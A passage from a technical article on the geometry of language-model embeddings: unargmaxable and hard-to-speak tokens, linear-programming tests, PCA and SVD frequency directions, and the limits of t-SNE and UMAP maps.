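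A model can still predict common tokens, because the final states it computes are not random directions. Training adjusts the final state at each position to give the correct token a high score. In the Calvin University notebook, a model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary continues "I visited Muskegon" with 20 tokens, 15 of which are among the first thousand entries of the vocabulary. If those thousand entries had average counts, they would together rank first on only about 2 percent of random directions. In the experiment, a quarter of them never ranked first.

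The region of final states that favour " the" could be wide without a random direction ever landing in it. Suppose " the" came first for every direction within 80 degrees of some axis. That region would contain 41 percent of all directions in three dimensions, but less than one part in 10²⁸ in 4,096 dimensions, where nearly all directions are almost exactly at right angles to any given axis. A model that has learned to produce final states in this region can still predict " the", even though 3 million random draws would almost certainly all miss it.

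Some evidence suggests that such useful directions exist. Language models' input and output embedding tables both tend to contain a direction along which a token's position tracks the logarithm of its frequency, often with a correlation of about 0.9. The most common tokens should be at or near the front along that direction, even if they rarely come first along a random one. Marks also found that random vectors in GPT-2-large mostly produced lists of unrelated words, which suggests that random directions seldom resemble anything a model uses.

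The reverse error is also possible. Training can push an under-trained token's output vector away from all the usual final states, and it can end up as a corner on the far side of the cloud. The token would then come first for random directions that point that way, but the model might never produce a final state there. So neither a positive count nor a zero count shows whether the model can output the token in practice.

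### Does training hide tokens in the middle?

The experimenter's best guess for why rare tokens would be in the interior was that all tokens absent from the training data end up there. Putting a token in the middle of the cloud guarantees the model never predicts it, which is the right behaviour if the token is never correct.

The guarantee holds, at least without a bias, but the gradients do not specifically move vectors into the middle, where it applies. As derived earlier, each wrong prediction moves an output vector directly away from the current final state, whether or not other tokens surround it. A vector far out on the side opposite the usual final states gets a lower logit than one in the middle, so minimizing the loss does not keep the vector in the middle. In an untied input table, an absent token's vector has no gradient, so it cannot learn a position. If absent tokens end up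 in the middle of GPT-J's input table, the cause is more likely to be something that acts on all rows together, such as the learned bias.

The experimenter did not know why the zero-count tokens and the weird tokens overlapped only in part, or whether rare tokens move inward during training while others move outward. He wanted to compute each token's distance from the hull of the others, which would be more informative than a yes-or-no result, but he doubted that the algorithm he had in mind would be practical in 4,096 dimensions. He also proposed repeating the test with more draws and on other GPT models, which would have taken too long on his laptop.

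GPT2-xl would be a good choice for this, because most of its weird tokens are farther from the centroid than average. By the estimates above, a token only 10 percent farther out than the rest should come first about 260 times in 3 million draws. The weird tokens should therefore have some of the highest counts in the vocabulary, and hardly any should have a count of zero, unless they are clustered so tightly that the first places are split among them.

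## Can a model be unable to output a token at all?

Testing random directions can turn up one that ranks a token first, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. Linear programming can give an exact answer because it covers every possible final state at once.

### A linear programme for one token

Let e_t be the output embedding of the token under test. In a model without biases, the token has the highest logit when

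(e_t − e_i) · h > 0 for every other token i

Each inequality confines the final state h to one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The token can come first only if some h is on the right side of every boundary. A linear programme, which maximises a quantity under linear constraints, can decide whether such an h exists:

maximise m

subject to (e_t − e_i) · h ≥ m for every other token i

and −1 ≤ h_k ≤ 1 for every coordinate of h

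Here m is the token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens. Setting h to zero makes all logits equal, so the solver can always reach m = 0. If the largest achievable m is above zero, the h that achieves it gives the token the highest logit; if it is zero, no h satisfies all the inequalities. Without a bias, doubling h doubles every difference between logits, so the limits on h keep m finite without affecting whether it can be above zero.

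The square from the previous section, with corners A (4, 0), B (0, 4), C (−4, 0) and D (0, −4), is small enough to do by hand. For the inner point P (1, 1) to come first, h must satisfy four inequalities:

P beats A: −3h₁ + h₂ > 0

P beats B: h₁ − 3h₂ > 0

P beats C: 5h₁ + h₂ > 0

P beats D: h₁ + 5h₂ > 0

Multiply the first two by 3 and add all four. Everything on the left cancels, which leaves 0 > 0, so no h exists.

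Dividing the multipliers 3, 3, 1 and 1 by their sum gives ⅜, ⅜, ⅛ and ⅛, the weights that make P an average of the four corners. In any number of dimensions, if the inequalities are infeasible, some set of multipliers cancels them, and those multipliers, divided by their sum, are the weights that make e_t an average of the other vectors. Anyone can therefore confirm a negative result with ordinary arithmetic, without trusting the solver.

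Infeasibility covers every final state, so no prompt can make the model rank the token first. Some other token is always at least as probable, so even under sampling, an unargmaxable token's probability can never exceed 50 percent. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) state the same limit in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* for whole sequences that a model can't produce by always choosing its top token.

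### How a bias changes the geometry

If each token has a learned bias b_i, its logit is e_i · h + b_i, which is also a single dot product:

(e_i, b_i) · (h, 1)

The bias becomes an extra coordinate of the token's vector, and the matching coordinate of the final state is always 1. If the token vectors are points in a plane, the bias is each point's height. An inner token can come first if it lies above the upper surface of the other tokens' convex hull. An inner token that lies below all the others is also a corner of the three-dimensional hull, but it can't come first, because that would require a final state whose last coordinate is negative.

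If the four corner tokens have a bias of zero and P has a bias of 0.1, P has the highest logit at h = 0, where every logit equals its bias. As h gets longer, the other tokens overtake P, so it ranks first only within about 0.07 of the origin.

A low bias can also make an exposed token harder to output. The point Q (2.1, 2.1) lies just outside the line from A to B, so without biases its logit leads by at most 0.14 per unit of length of h. If its bias is 1 lower than the others, it comes first only for some final states longer than about 7.07. An exposed token therefore stays reachable if the length of h is unlimited, but can become unreachable if the model limits that length.

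*Stolen Probability* set biases aside because they only multiply a word's odds by a constant and were small in practice. But Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, showed that biases let a model rank tokens in more ways. With four tokens in a plane, a model without biases can produce 12 of the 24 possible rankings, and one with biases can produce 18. The additional rankings occupy bounded regions, such as the small patch around the origin where P comes first.

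### How normalisation limits the final state

GPT-2 has no separate output bias, but its final normalisation creates one. As *LogitLens without bias (GPT2)* sets out, this step subtracts the mean of the state's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each number by a learned weight γ and adds a learned shift β. Call the vector n after the first two operations. The logit is then

e_i · (γ ⊙ n + β) = (γ ⊙ e_i) · n + e_i · β

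where ⊙ means multiplying number by number. The last term does not depend on the text, so it acts as a bias.

The numbers in n have a mean of zero and a mean square of one, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Their squares add up to d, so n always has length √d, which is 27.7 in the smallest GPT-2 and 40 in GPT2-xl. A code comment in *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm_pre.py*, from the TransformerLens library for studying models' internals, describes the subtraction as deleting one direction and the division as projecting the state onto a sphere.

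With a bias, this fixed length can change whether the model is able to output a token. The table shows the results for P and Q, each tested separately against the four corners, whose biases are zero.

| Token | Bias | If h can be any vector | If h must have length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | Never first | Never first |
| P | 0.1 | First only within 0.07 of the origin | Never first |
| P | 2 | First only within 1.41 of the origin | First in some directions |
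| Q | 0 | First in some directions | First in some directions |
| Q | −1 | First only for some states longer than 7.07 | Never first |

A linear programme can't require h to have a particular length, because the vectors of that length form a sphere, which is curved. It can instead search a box that contains the sphere. If there is no solution in the box, there is none on the sphere, but the model may be unable to produce a solution found in the box.

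Even if a solution exists on the sphere, the layers may not produce that state from any text. *The Geometry of LLM Logits (an analytical outer bound)* uses the same normalisation to enclose all of a model's logits in a bounded convex region, and notes that real text may not reach every point in it. Meyer and colleagues add that a model stores its numbers with finite precision, so it can miss a region of final states that is too small. They apply this mainly to long sequences, whose regions shrink exponentially with length.

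### Hard-to-speak and unspeakable tokens in GPT-2

In 2023 another researcher at SERI-MATS, where Rumbelow and Watkins had found the weird tokens, tested whether GPT-2 could output them. A quick first test used each token's own output vector as the final state. If another token gets a higher logit, the token is "hard to speak". A token is "unspeakable" only if no direction of the final state produces it.

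In the toy vocabulary from the first section, "hat" (3, 4) is hard to speak. It fails the quick check because, with its own vector as the final state, its logit is 25 while that of "cat" (8, 6) is 48. But "hat" comes first when the final state is (−1, 2), so it is not unspeakable. Without a bias, passing the quick check proves that a token can come first, but a token that fails may still come first for another final state.

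In the smallest GPT-2, 59 tokens failed the quick check. Going by the byte order of GPT-2's vocabulary, 45 of these are single bytes: twelve of the thirteen values that never occur in valid UTF-8, all the control characters except the line break, and one byte that begins some rare characters. The other 14 include " TheNitrome", " externalTo" and "rawdownload". None is a common English string. The quick check therefore looks much more precise than the random-direction test, which also picked out most keyboard characters, although that test used a different model, GPT-J.

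For 53 of the 59 tokens, the token that scored highest was " pione", a fragment of "pioneer". In GPT2-xl, 33 printable tokens failed, including " practition" and " antidepress", and "rawdownload" scored highest for 29 of them. When one token scores highest for so many unrelated strings, their vectors probably point in nearly the same direction, as expected if training has pushed them all the same way. The token whose vector extends farthest in that direction then gets the highest score.

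The researcher next ran a linear programme on the printable tokens that had failed.

| Model | Printable hard-to-speak tokens | Unspeakable in the first run | Unspeakable after adding the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 14 | 11 | Not reported |
| GPT2-xl | 33 | 4 | 33 |

The first run suggested that larger models have more hard-to-speak tokens but fewer unspeakable ones, and that a model as large as GPT-3 might have no unspeakable tokens. The researcher then noticed that the programme had omitted the bias. With the bias included, all 33 tokens in GPT2-xl appeared to be unspeakable, and the trend disappeared.

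A notice now at the top of the study warns of an important bug and says there are probably more hard-to-speak tokens and fewer unspeakable ones than the text suggests. It does not describe the bug or give corrected counts.

The published code has at least one error that could inflate the number of unspeakable tokens. It requires a token to score higher than every token in the vocabulary, including itself, by a small margin, so the constraints should be impossible to satisfy even for " the". For " externalTo", the solver found no solution at a margin of 0.000000101 but returned a direction at 0.0000001, probably because it tolerates violations up to about that size. The researcher took this as evidence that " externalTo" is unspeakable, but the same threshold should appear for any token.

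That left a second step, which checked whether the token had the highest logit in the direction the solver returned. But the programme maximises the token's logit instead of its lead over the other tokens, which tends to produce ties. For "hat" it would return (−0.4, 1), where "hat" and "cat" both have a logit of 2.8, so the result would depend on rounding. Maximising the lead gives (−1, 1), where "hat" leads by 3.

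The code also keeps every coordinate between −1 and 1. This is harmless without a bias, but with one it excludes almost every state GPT-2 can produce. Those states have length √d, which a vector within these limits reaches only if every coordinate is −1 or 1. If the second run kept these limits, the result for GPT2-xl is weak evidence about the real model.

With a correctly written linear programme, only rounding errors could make this optimiser miss a direction that a stronger one would find, because the method can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally the best. The counts for both models remain unsettled until someone repeats the test with corrected code.

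### From small models to large ones

The first search for such tokens used much smaller models. In *Stolen Probability*, Demeter, Kimmel and Downey trained six models on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles with a vocabulary of about 33,000 words. Three were AWD-LSTMs, an older recurrent design, and three used a mixture of softmaxes (MoS), which averages the probabilities from several softmaxes.

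Their software for computing convex hulls was too slow above ten dimensions, so they used an approximation. For each word, it ruled out a range of directions around the line to every other word, and it classified the word as interior if no directions were left. In ten dimensions, where they could compare it with the exact hull, the approximation found 68 percent of the interior words, and nearly all the words it classified as interior were correct.

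The table gives the highest probability each word reached anywhere in the training text, averaged over the top 500 words in each group.

| Model | Dimensions | Interior words | Average highest probability, interior | Average highest probability, other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 50 | 6,155 | 0.004% | 44.3% |
| AWD-LSTM | 100 | 5,205 | 0.018% | 89.2% |
| AWD-LSTM | 200 | 2,064 | 0.113% | 99.0% |
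| MoS | 50 | 4,631 | 0.4% | 76.5% |
| MoS | 100 | 4,371 | 8.6% | 92.9% |
| MoS | 200 | 2,009 | 40.0% | 97.3% |

The gap is large, so the method clearly found words that the models rarely favoured. The counts of interior words are much less reliable. Demeter and colleagues widened the excluded range until at least 1,000 words counted as interior, so every model was bound to have some, and they could not check the method above ten dimensions. In the MoS models, an interior word can also be the most probable, because a word ranked second in each softmax can have the highest average probability.

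Grivas and colleagues replaced the approximation with an exact test. Their linear programme looks for the largest ball that fits inside the region where a token scores highest, so the ball's radius also shows how wide that region is. They restricted every coordinate of h to between −100 and 100. To save time, they first ran a simple search that starts from the token's own vector, like the quick check on GPT-2. If another token scores higher there, the search reflects h across the boundary between the two tokens and tries again, up to 2,500 times. They ran the exact test only on tokens for which the search found no solution within these limits.

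A test of 150 public models took three days on one desktop processor. None of the seven language models (six BERT-family models and the smallest GPT-2) had any unargmaxable tokens, but 13 of the 143 translation models did.

| Source of the translation models | Tested | With unargmaxable tokens | Dimensions | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | 32 | 13 | 512 | Yes |
| FAIR | 4 | 0 | 1,024 | No |
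| Edinburgh | 82 | 0 | 500 or 512 | Yes |
| Bergamot | 25 | 0 | 256 to 1,024 | Yes |

The Arabic-to-English model from Helsinki had the most affected tokens, 184. Across the 13 models, 307 were single characters. The paper gives the total as both 427 and 476, but single characters are the majority either way. Most of the others were the placeholder for unknown text or jumbled strings of accented letters. Only two were word stems: "erecti", which came mainly from misspellings and rare words in clinical text, and the capitalised Russian "Предварительны", most of the word for "preliminary". Grivas and colleagues left out tokens containing digits or punctuation and tokens in the wrong script, so the full number may be higher.

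The limits on h seem to account for many of these cases. In the Arabic-to-English model, the simple search failed for only 40 tokens, so at least 144 of the 184 must have had a winning final state outside the limits. These tokens are like Q with its low bias. The limits were realistic for the two models that Grivas and colleagues checked on 10 million sentence pairs each, since no coordinate of h went beyond 95.4 in either direction.

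The 11 unspeakable tokens in the 2023 study's first run conflict with the finding by Grivas and colleagues that every token in GPT-2 can receive the highest score. Their test allows any h in 768 dimensions, whereas GPT-2's normalisation removes one direction, which might matter for a few tokens. The errors in the 2023 code are a likelier explanation. But the finding applies only to the output table, not to the normalised states, so it doesn't rule out tokens that the shift β makes unreachable.

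*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* later ran the same code on two transformers to test whether unargmaxable words could be a reason why looking up similar passages improves a model's predictions. It found no such words in either model, so it abandoned the idea.

No published token-by-token test of a model from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (October 2026) still cites the 2022 results as evidence of the output layer's limits in practice. A token-by-token test would not necessarily need the model's weights. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) points out that all of a model's possible logits lie in a space with far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. An outsider who collects enough outputs can reconstruct this space and search it for a point where a given token has the highest logit.

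### Why dimension matters more than vocabulary size

In isotropic noise, as in the previous section, a token is a corner of the hull if it reaches farther along its own offset from the centroid than any other token does. With standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions, it reaches about σ√d, and the farthest of n other tokens typically reaches about σ√(2 ln n). The token is therefore almost certain to be a corner if d is well above

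2 ln n

For 10,000 tokens the formula gives 18 dimensions. Grivas and colleagues found a similar threshold with random weights, where unargmaxable tokens were no longer expected beyond about 30 dimensions. The formula gives 22 for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and 25 for 260,000 tokens. Multiplying the vocabulary by five adds only about three dimensions, and current models have thousands. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) relies on the same effect. It argues that nearly every token can come first in any model, so a model's possible top tokens can't identify it, but its longer rankings can.

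Trained vectors are not random, though, and Demeter and colleagues stressed that the effect they found comes from how the vectors are arranged. If all the token vectors lie on a circle, two dimensions are enough for the model to be able to output every token, because each vector is a corner and its token scores highest when h points at it. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that a model with only two dimensions can in theory pick out the most likely token every time. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) extends this to ties, showing that an output layer needs 2k dimensions to give any k tokens equal probability and all others none.

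These proofs assume that h can be as long and as precise as necessary. With 50,257 tokens evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the top token's logit exceeds its neighbours' by only 0.000000008 for each unit of length in h. This gap is too small to be usable with a normalised state. Extra dimensions help because they allow tokens to be further apart, even when fewer dimensions would be enough in theory.

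The arrangement can also vary by chance. Three Edinburgh models for Chinese-to-English translation differed only in their random starting values, yet the simple search failed for 8 tokens in one, 3 in another and 366 in the third. The exact test showed that all of these tokens could rank first.

### Unargmaxable and under-trained tokens

GPT-2's vocabulary contains the thirteen byte values that never occur in valid UTF-8. The exact test on its output table showed that each of them can get the highest score for some final state, so a token can be under-trained without being unargmaxable. This fits the earlier point that such a token can be a corner of the hull on the side facing away from the usual final states.

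The interior words in *Stolen Probability* are evidence that the reverse can also happen. When Demeter and colleagues blended in predictions based on counts of three-word sequences, perplexity on these words in the training text fell from 700 to 157. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely choices for the next word. They could measure this drop only because the words occur in that text. Demeter and colleagues suggest "America" as a word at risk. It is fairly infrequent, so its vector may be short and end up inside the hull, yet it is almost certain to follow "the United States of".

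Rare tokens are more likely to have this problem. In the models that Grivas and colleagues tested, the tokens that were unargmaxable, or that took the search algorithm the most steps to show otherwise, were mostly infrequent. The researchers suspect that final states that are hard for a search algorithm to find are also hard for a model to learn to produce, since training is also a step-by-step search. Some tokens that pass the exact test may therefore still be very difficult for a model to output, but the researchers did not test this.

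## What do principal components and two-dimensional maps show?

Principal component analysis (PCA) computes its directions from the arrangement of the tokens in the embedding table. Most random directions reveal little because they don't depend on that arrangement. The first principal component is the direction along which the tokens spread out most. Each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones, up to the number of dimensions.

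### From a table to its components

PCA first subtracts the centroid from every token's vector. It then builds a square matrix with one row and one column per dimension. To compute the entry for a pair of coordinates, it multiplies the two numbers in each token's vector and adds up the products over the vocabulary. The principal components are this matrix's eigenvectors, the vectors that keep their direction when the matrix multiplies them. Each component's eigenvalue, the factor by which the matrix stretches it, equals the sum of the tokens' squared positions along that component.

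In the toy vocabulary, "hat" (3, 4), "cat" (8, 6) and "at" (1, −1) have the centroid (4, 3). Subtracting it gives the centred vectors (−1, 1), (4, 3) and (−3, −4). The squares add up to 26 for each coordinate, and the products of the two coordinates add up to 23, so the matrix of these sums has rows (26, 23) and (23, 26). This matrix multiplies (1, 1) by 49 and (1, −1) by 3. The first component therefore points along (1, 1) and accounts for 49/(49 + 3), or 94 percent, of the total spread.

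Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds such directions without the intermediate matrix. It writes the table W, with one row per token, as a product:

W = U S Vᵀ

The columns of V are directions in the embedding space. S holds one singular value for each direction, sorted from largest to smallest. A token's position along direction i is S_i times its entry in column i of U. If the table is centred, the directions are the principal components and the squared singular values are the eigenvalues. As *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) points out, each squared singular value then measures how widely the tokens spread along its direction, weighting every token equally.

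Without centring, the result can be quite different. For n tokens with centroid m, and any direction u of length 1,

Σ (u · x)² = Σ (u · (x − m))² + n (u · m)²

PCA maximises the first term on the right, while an uncentred SVD maximises the whole sum. The last term is larger for directions closer to that of the centroid. The table gives the toy tokens' positions under both methods.

| Token | PCA, first direction | PCA, second direction | Uncentred SVD, first direction | Uncentred SVD, second direction |
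|---|---|---|---|---|
| hat | 0 | −1.41 | 4.87 | −1.14 |
| cat | 4.95 | 0.71 | 9.99 | 0.54 |
| at | −4.95 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 1.41 |

The first uncentred direction is 3 degrees from the centroid's direction, compared with 8 degrees for the first principal component. In a table like GPT-J's, where the centroid accounts for about three quarters of the average squared vector length, the first uncentred direction would be almost exactly the centroid's. It would indicate where the cloud is, and only the later directions would describe its shape.

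### Frequency among the leading directions

Researchers first noticed the influence of frequency in older word vectors. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) applied PCA to word2vec, GloVe and several other embedding tables. After subtracting the centroid, they found that roughly ten of 300 dimensions had much more spread than the rest. A word's position on the first two components tracked its frequency, although they showed this only in a plot.

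They then removed the centroid and the top two or three components, and compared the similarity of the resulting vectors with human ratings. GloVe's largest gain, from 46.4 to 52.0, was on a test of rare words. We would expect this if the removed components had been separating rare words from common words with similar meanings. But word2vec gained only 0.6 points on the same test.

In *FRAGE*, Gong, He and colleagues (2018) made similar plots for word2vec and for the embeddings of a translation model. The most frequent 20 percent of words occupied different regions from the rest, which they counted as rare. They also reported that over 90 percent of the nearest neighbours of rare words were rare, but chance alone would give a figure not much lower, because rare words made up 80 percent of the vocabulary.

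Plotting points in two colours can also make a smooth gradient look like two groups. A gap between the groups on the plot would have shown that they are separate, since projection never lengthens a distance.

In December 2021, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applied an uncentred SVD to the weights of the smallest GPT-2 model. The first direction was almost exactly that of the centroid, as the formula predicts. The next two directions split the vocabulary into tokens with a leading space and tokens without one, so the clearest division on GPT-2's leading directions is unrelated to rarity.

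Frequency was harder to locate, but the researcher found three measures that partly tracked it: the position along the first direction, the vector's length, and the value of a single coordinate, number 138 of 768. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) similarly reports that frequent tokens in Pythia-12B tend to have higher values in a few unusual coordinates of the output table.

The most extensive recent evidence comes from *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026), which examined output tables from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia families. In every model, a plot of the first two principal components showed a gradient from rare tokens to punctuation and articles.

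They also used regression, rather than PCA, to find the single direction that best encodes frequency. The regression chooses the vector d whose dot product with each token's embedding is as close as possible to the logarithm of the token's frequency, up to a constant. Because d has thousands of adjustable numbers, the fit can partly succeed by chance. With the 4,096 dimensions of Pythia-6.9B and about 35,000 tokens, even random vectors would explain roughly 12 percent of the variation. Training improves the fit well beyond that level. Over the first few hundred steps, the mismatch between the fitted and actual frequency distributions fell by a factor of ten.

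Adding more of d to the final state raises the scores of common tokens, which are sensible guesses when the text gives few clues. Liu and colleagues found that the final state's component along d was large at the start of a passage and shrank as the context became more informative. It stayed large when they shuffled the passage's tokens.

But directions other than the leading ones also encode token frequency. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied one model each from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. For each model, they estimated the final state that would make it predict each token at its overall frequency. They then removed one singular direction at a time from this state and measured how much the logits of the 100 most common tokens changed. Removing the directions with the largest and the smallest singular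 values changed these logits the most.

The effect at the small end looks odd, because tokens hardly spread along those directions. It makes sense once we write out the calculation. Let log p be the list of log frequencies and u_i column i of U. The estimated state's component along direction i is (log p · u_i) / S_i. The output table multiplies this by S_i again, so removing the direction changes token j's logit by

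−(log p · u_i) × U_ji

The singular value cancels, so the result depends on how much token j stands out along the direction. A hundred tokens can dominate a direction without adding much to the overall spread of a 150,000-token vocabulary.

### One end of a scale, or a group apart?

The gradient that Liu and colleagues found doesn't show where under-trained tokens lie. They left out the rarest 30 percent of each vocabulary, about 15,000 tokens in Pythia, because frequency estimates for such tokens are poor. Every token in the fit appeared at least once in their sample of text. For Pythia, the sample was only about three million tokens, so the frequency estimates are rough even for the rarest tokens in the fit.

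The gradient is hard to extend to tokens that never occur, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and such a token has no position on a log-frequency axis. Throughout training, updates push the token's output vector away from the usual final states, so the vector could end up short of the rare end of the gradient or beyond it.

In GPT-2, for example, the researcher at Redwood Research plotted the length of each token's vector against its value in coordinate 138 and saw a small, dense clump away from the main cloud. The clump contained strings that seemed to come from web page code and other machine-readable files. In most of the vocabulary, common tokens have short vectors and high values in coordinate 138. The tokens in the clump also had short vectors, but their values in coordinate 138 were low, like those of rare tokens.

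These tokens stood out because the two measures gave conflicting results for them. Neither value was extreme, so ranking by either measure alone would have hidden them among many ordinary tokens. The researcher guessed that these strings were common in the tokenizer's training text but not in the model's. Rumbelow and Watkins reported their weird tokens and proposed the same explanation more than a year later.

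This result comes from a single model, and the plot used a coordinate and a length instead of two components. It fits the finding that GPT-2's rarest tokens clump together. Most likely, uncommon tokens lie along a continuous gradient, while tokens that almost never appeared in training can form a clump that need not be at the end of the gradient.

PCA can reveal such a clump more easily than projection onto a random line can, but the clump may not stand out in a plot of the first two components. Suppose 100 of GPT-J's 50,257 tokens were at the ordinary distance from the centroid, all in the same direction. They would contribute 0.2 percent of the total variance. The average component in 4,096 dimensions accounts for 0.024 percent, so if the other tokens were scattered evenly in all directions, the clump would produce the first component. In a real embedding table, frequency, leading spaces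 and different scripts all produce larger differences, and the clump's direction could be far down the list of components.

*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found that frequency keeps influencing the geometry of embeddings throughout training, but its method could not fully separate frequency from some of the other properties it tested. A component that tracks frequency may therefore partly reflect another property, such as grammar or word length.

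### Reading training data from singular vectors

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, published in May 2026, uses SVD to draw conclusions about what companies trained their models on. The method takes five lines of code. It decomposes the output table without centring it, then lists the 20 tokens with the highest entries in each of the first 30 columns of U. It measures how closely the tokens in a list belong together by averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs.

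| Model | First singular value | Second singular value | Ratio | Group with the highest reported similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.76 | 11.44 | 1.90 | Punctuation and common short words (0.30) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 409.66 | 107.16 | 3.82 | English spellings with the old long s (0.88) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 135.43 | 22.88 | 5.92 | Korean characters (0.64) |

Many of the lists are easy to interpret. In gpt-oss-120b, one contains capitalised programming terms such as "INTERNAL", "VALID" and "RESULT", another contains Chinese characters, and a third contains only numbers. In Gemma, one list consists of French plural adjectives and another of adverbs such as "ironically" and "inevitably". Some of Qwen's lists contain words described in the paper as unfit to print. These lists appear both before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

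The paper takes the drop from the first singular value to the second as a sign of each company's approach to its data. A simpler explanation is that the centroid of the embedding table is away from the origin. The farther away it is, the larger the first singular value of an uncentred SVD, whatever the training text contained. Repeating the analysis on centred tables would show how much of the difference remains.

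The lists also cover only one end of each direction. Which end counts as the top depends on the software's choice of sign, because reversing the signs of a column of U and the matching column of V leaves their product unchanged. The paper does not list the tokens at the other end, which are just as extreme.

The paper's boldest inference is that Google trained Gemma on a large volume of digitised old books, because tokens such as "myſelf" and "Monſieur" dominate several of the model's leading directions. The weights alone can't establish this. These strings must have been common in the tokenizer's training text, but they may have been much rarer in the model's. In that case, their output vectors could have ended up nearly parallel, which would also produce a cosine similarity of 0.88. The token lists for other leading directions in Gemma include "GEBURTSDATUM" and "Personendaten", field names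 from German Wikipedia's biographical data, which look more like typical under-trained tokens than evidence of broad training data.

Nobody outside Google can count these tokens in Gemma's training data, and the paper checks none of its claims against a corpus. It could have tested the method on a model with public training data, such as Pythia or OLMo, by comparing the lists of leading tokens with token counts. The paper suggests that Google deliberately shaped Gemma's singular values, but labels this idea as pure speculation.

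The same paper proposes a score for finding glitch tokens. For each token, it adds up the absolute entries of its row in U, each multiplied by the matching singular value. Since S_i times the entry is the token's position along direction i, the score is simply the sum of the absolute positions:

score = |x · v₁| + |x · v₂| + … + |x · v_d|

For a vector x with no special alignment, the score is about 0.8 × √d times the vector's length. The score therefore mostly measures length, and it is not actually weighted by the singular values, though it appears to be. In gpt-oss-120b, the lowest scores belong to reserved entries at the end of the vocabulary, which Finke had also found to have very short vectors.

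The paper flags tokens that score more than two standard deviations below the mean, which gives 9,819 candidates in gpt-oss-120b, 5,543 in Gemma and 5,885 in Qwen. These counts are not estimates of the number of under-trained tokens, because about 2.3 percent of any normal distribution lies below that cutoff, so it would flag thousands of tokens even if none were under-trained.

### How t-SNE and UMAP draw a map

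The coloured maps of embeddings in papers and blog posts usually come from t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) or UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). Both methods start from a list of which tokens are close to each other in the embedding table, then move points on a plane until neighbours in the table are mostly neighbours on the map. Unlike principal component analysis, neither method projects the tokens onto lines.

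In t-SNE, each token i gives every other token j a share of its attention that falls with distance:

p(j given i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²)

The sum covers all tokens except i. The program sets the width σ_i separately for each token so that all tokens have about the same effective number of neighbours, often 30, whether their surroundings are crowded or sparse. It then averages the shares in the two directions for every pair.

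The program computes a similar share for each pair of points on the map, in proportion to 1 / (1 + squared distance between them). It moves the points by gradient descent to make the two sets of shares match. The penalty is heavy when close neighbours in the table end up far apart on the map, and light when distant tokens end up close together.

UMAP links each token to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, 15 by default. It gives the link to the closest neighbour full strength, however far away that neighbour is. It then pulls linked points together on the map and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart.

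These rules make the size of a cluster on the map almost meaningless. Suppose one group of tokens is an exact copy of another but ten times as wide, and the groups are far apart. In t-SNE, the widths σ_i are also ten times as large in the larger group, so the shares within the two groups are identical and nothing in them makes one group larger on the map. The map therefore loses important information about under-trained tokens. In GPT-J, the distances between the innermost tokens are typically less than a tenth of those between ordinary tokens, but a map could draw the innermost tokens as widely spaced as any other group.

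The gaps between groups on a t-SNE map are also unreliable. Once two groups are far enough apart in the original data, the shares between them are practically zero, and they stay practically zero if the distance doubles. The width of the gap on the map then depends on how all the groups repel each other, on the settings and on the random start. With a small number of neighbours, t-SNE can also show separate clumps in data that have none, because it treats chance differences in local distances as structure.

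No other method could produce an accurate flat map of such a table. At most three points in a plane can be equally far from each other, but GPT-J has over 50,000 tokens, and nearly every pair is about 1.42 apart. If a map kept every pair of points at least one unit apart, even the tightest arrangement would fill a disc about 235 units across, so distances that are almost equal in the table would range from 1 to about 235 on the map.

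An isolated cluster on a t-SNE or UMAP map can still be a useful lead. But we have to measure distances in the original embedding table to find out whether its tokens are unusually close together or far from all the others.

### Is there a surface to flatten?

UMAP assumes that the data lie on or near a manifold, a shape that looks flat up close, like the surface of a ball. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this assumption on the input embedding tables of four models.

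The test counts how many tokens lie within a radius r of a given token. Doubling the radius gives four times as many points on a flat surface and eight times as many in a solid. In general, the count grows as r to the power of the dimension, so the slope of a plot of log count against log radius equals the dimension. For the token "#" in GPT-2, the slope was about 53, so a radius 10 percent larger contains more than 150 times as many tokens.

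The null hypothesis is that a token's neighbourhood is part of a manifold that bends no more sharply than a set limit. A limit is needed because a smooth curve with enough bends can pass through any finite set of points. If the slope changes significantly as the radius grows, the test rejects the hypothesis for that token.

Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser hypothesis, which allows a "fiber bundle", a shape with different dimensions at small and large scales. On a long, narrow strip, for example, a small circle grows in two dimensions, but once it is wider than the strip, it takes in new points only along the strip's length. In a fiber bundle the slope can fall as the radius grows but never rise, so they rejected the hypothesis when the slope rose significantly.

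| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | 0.1% of the vocabulary | Smallest p-value | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, large radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 0.00000003 | 389 | 14 |
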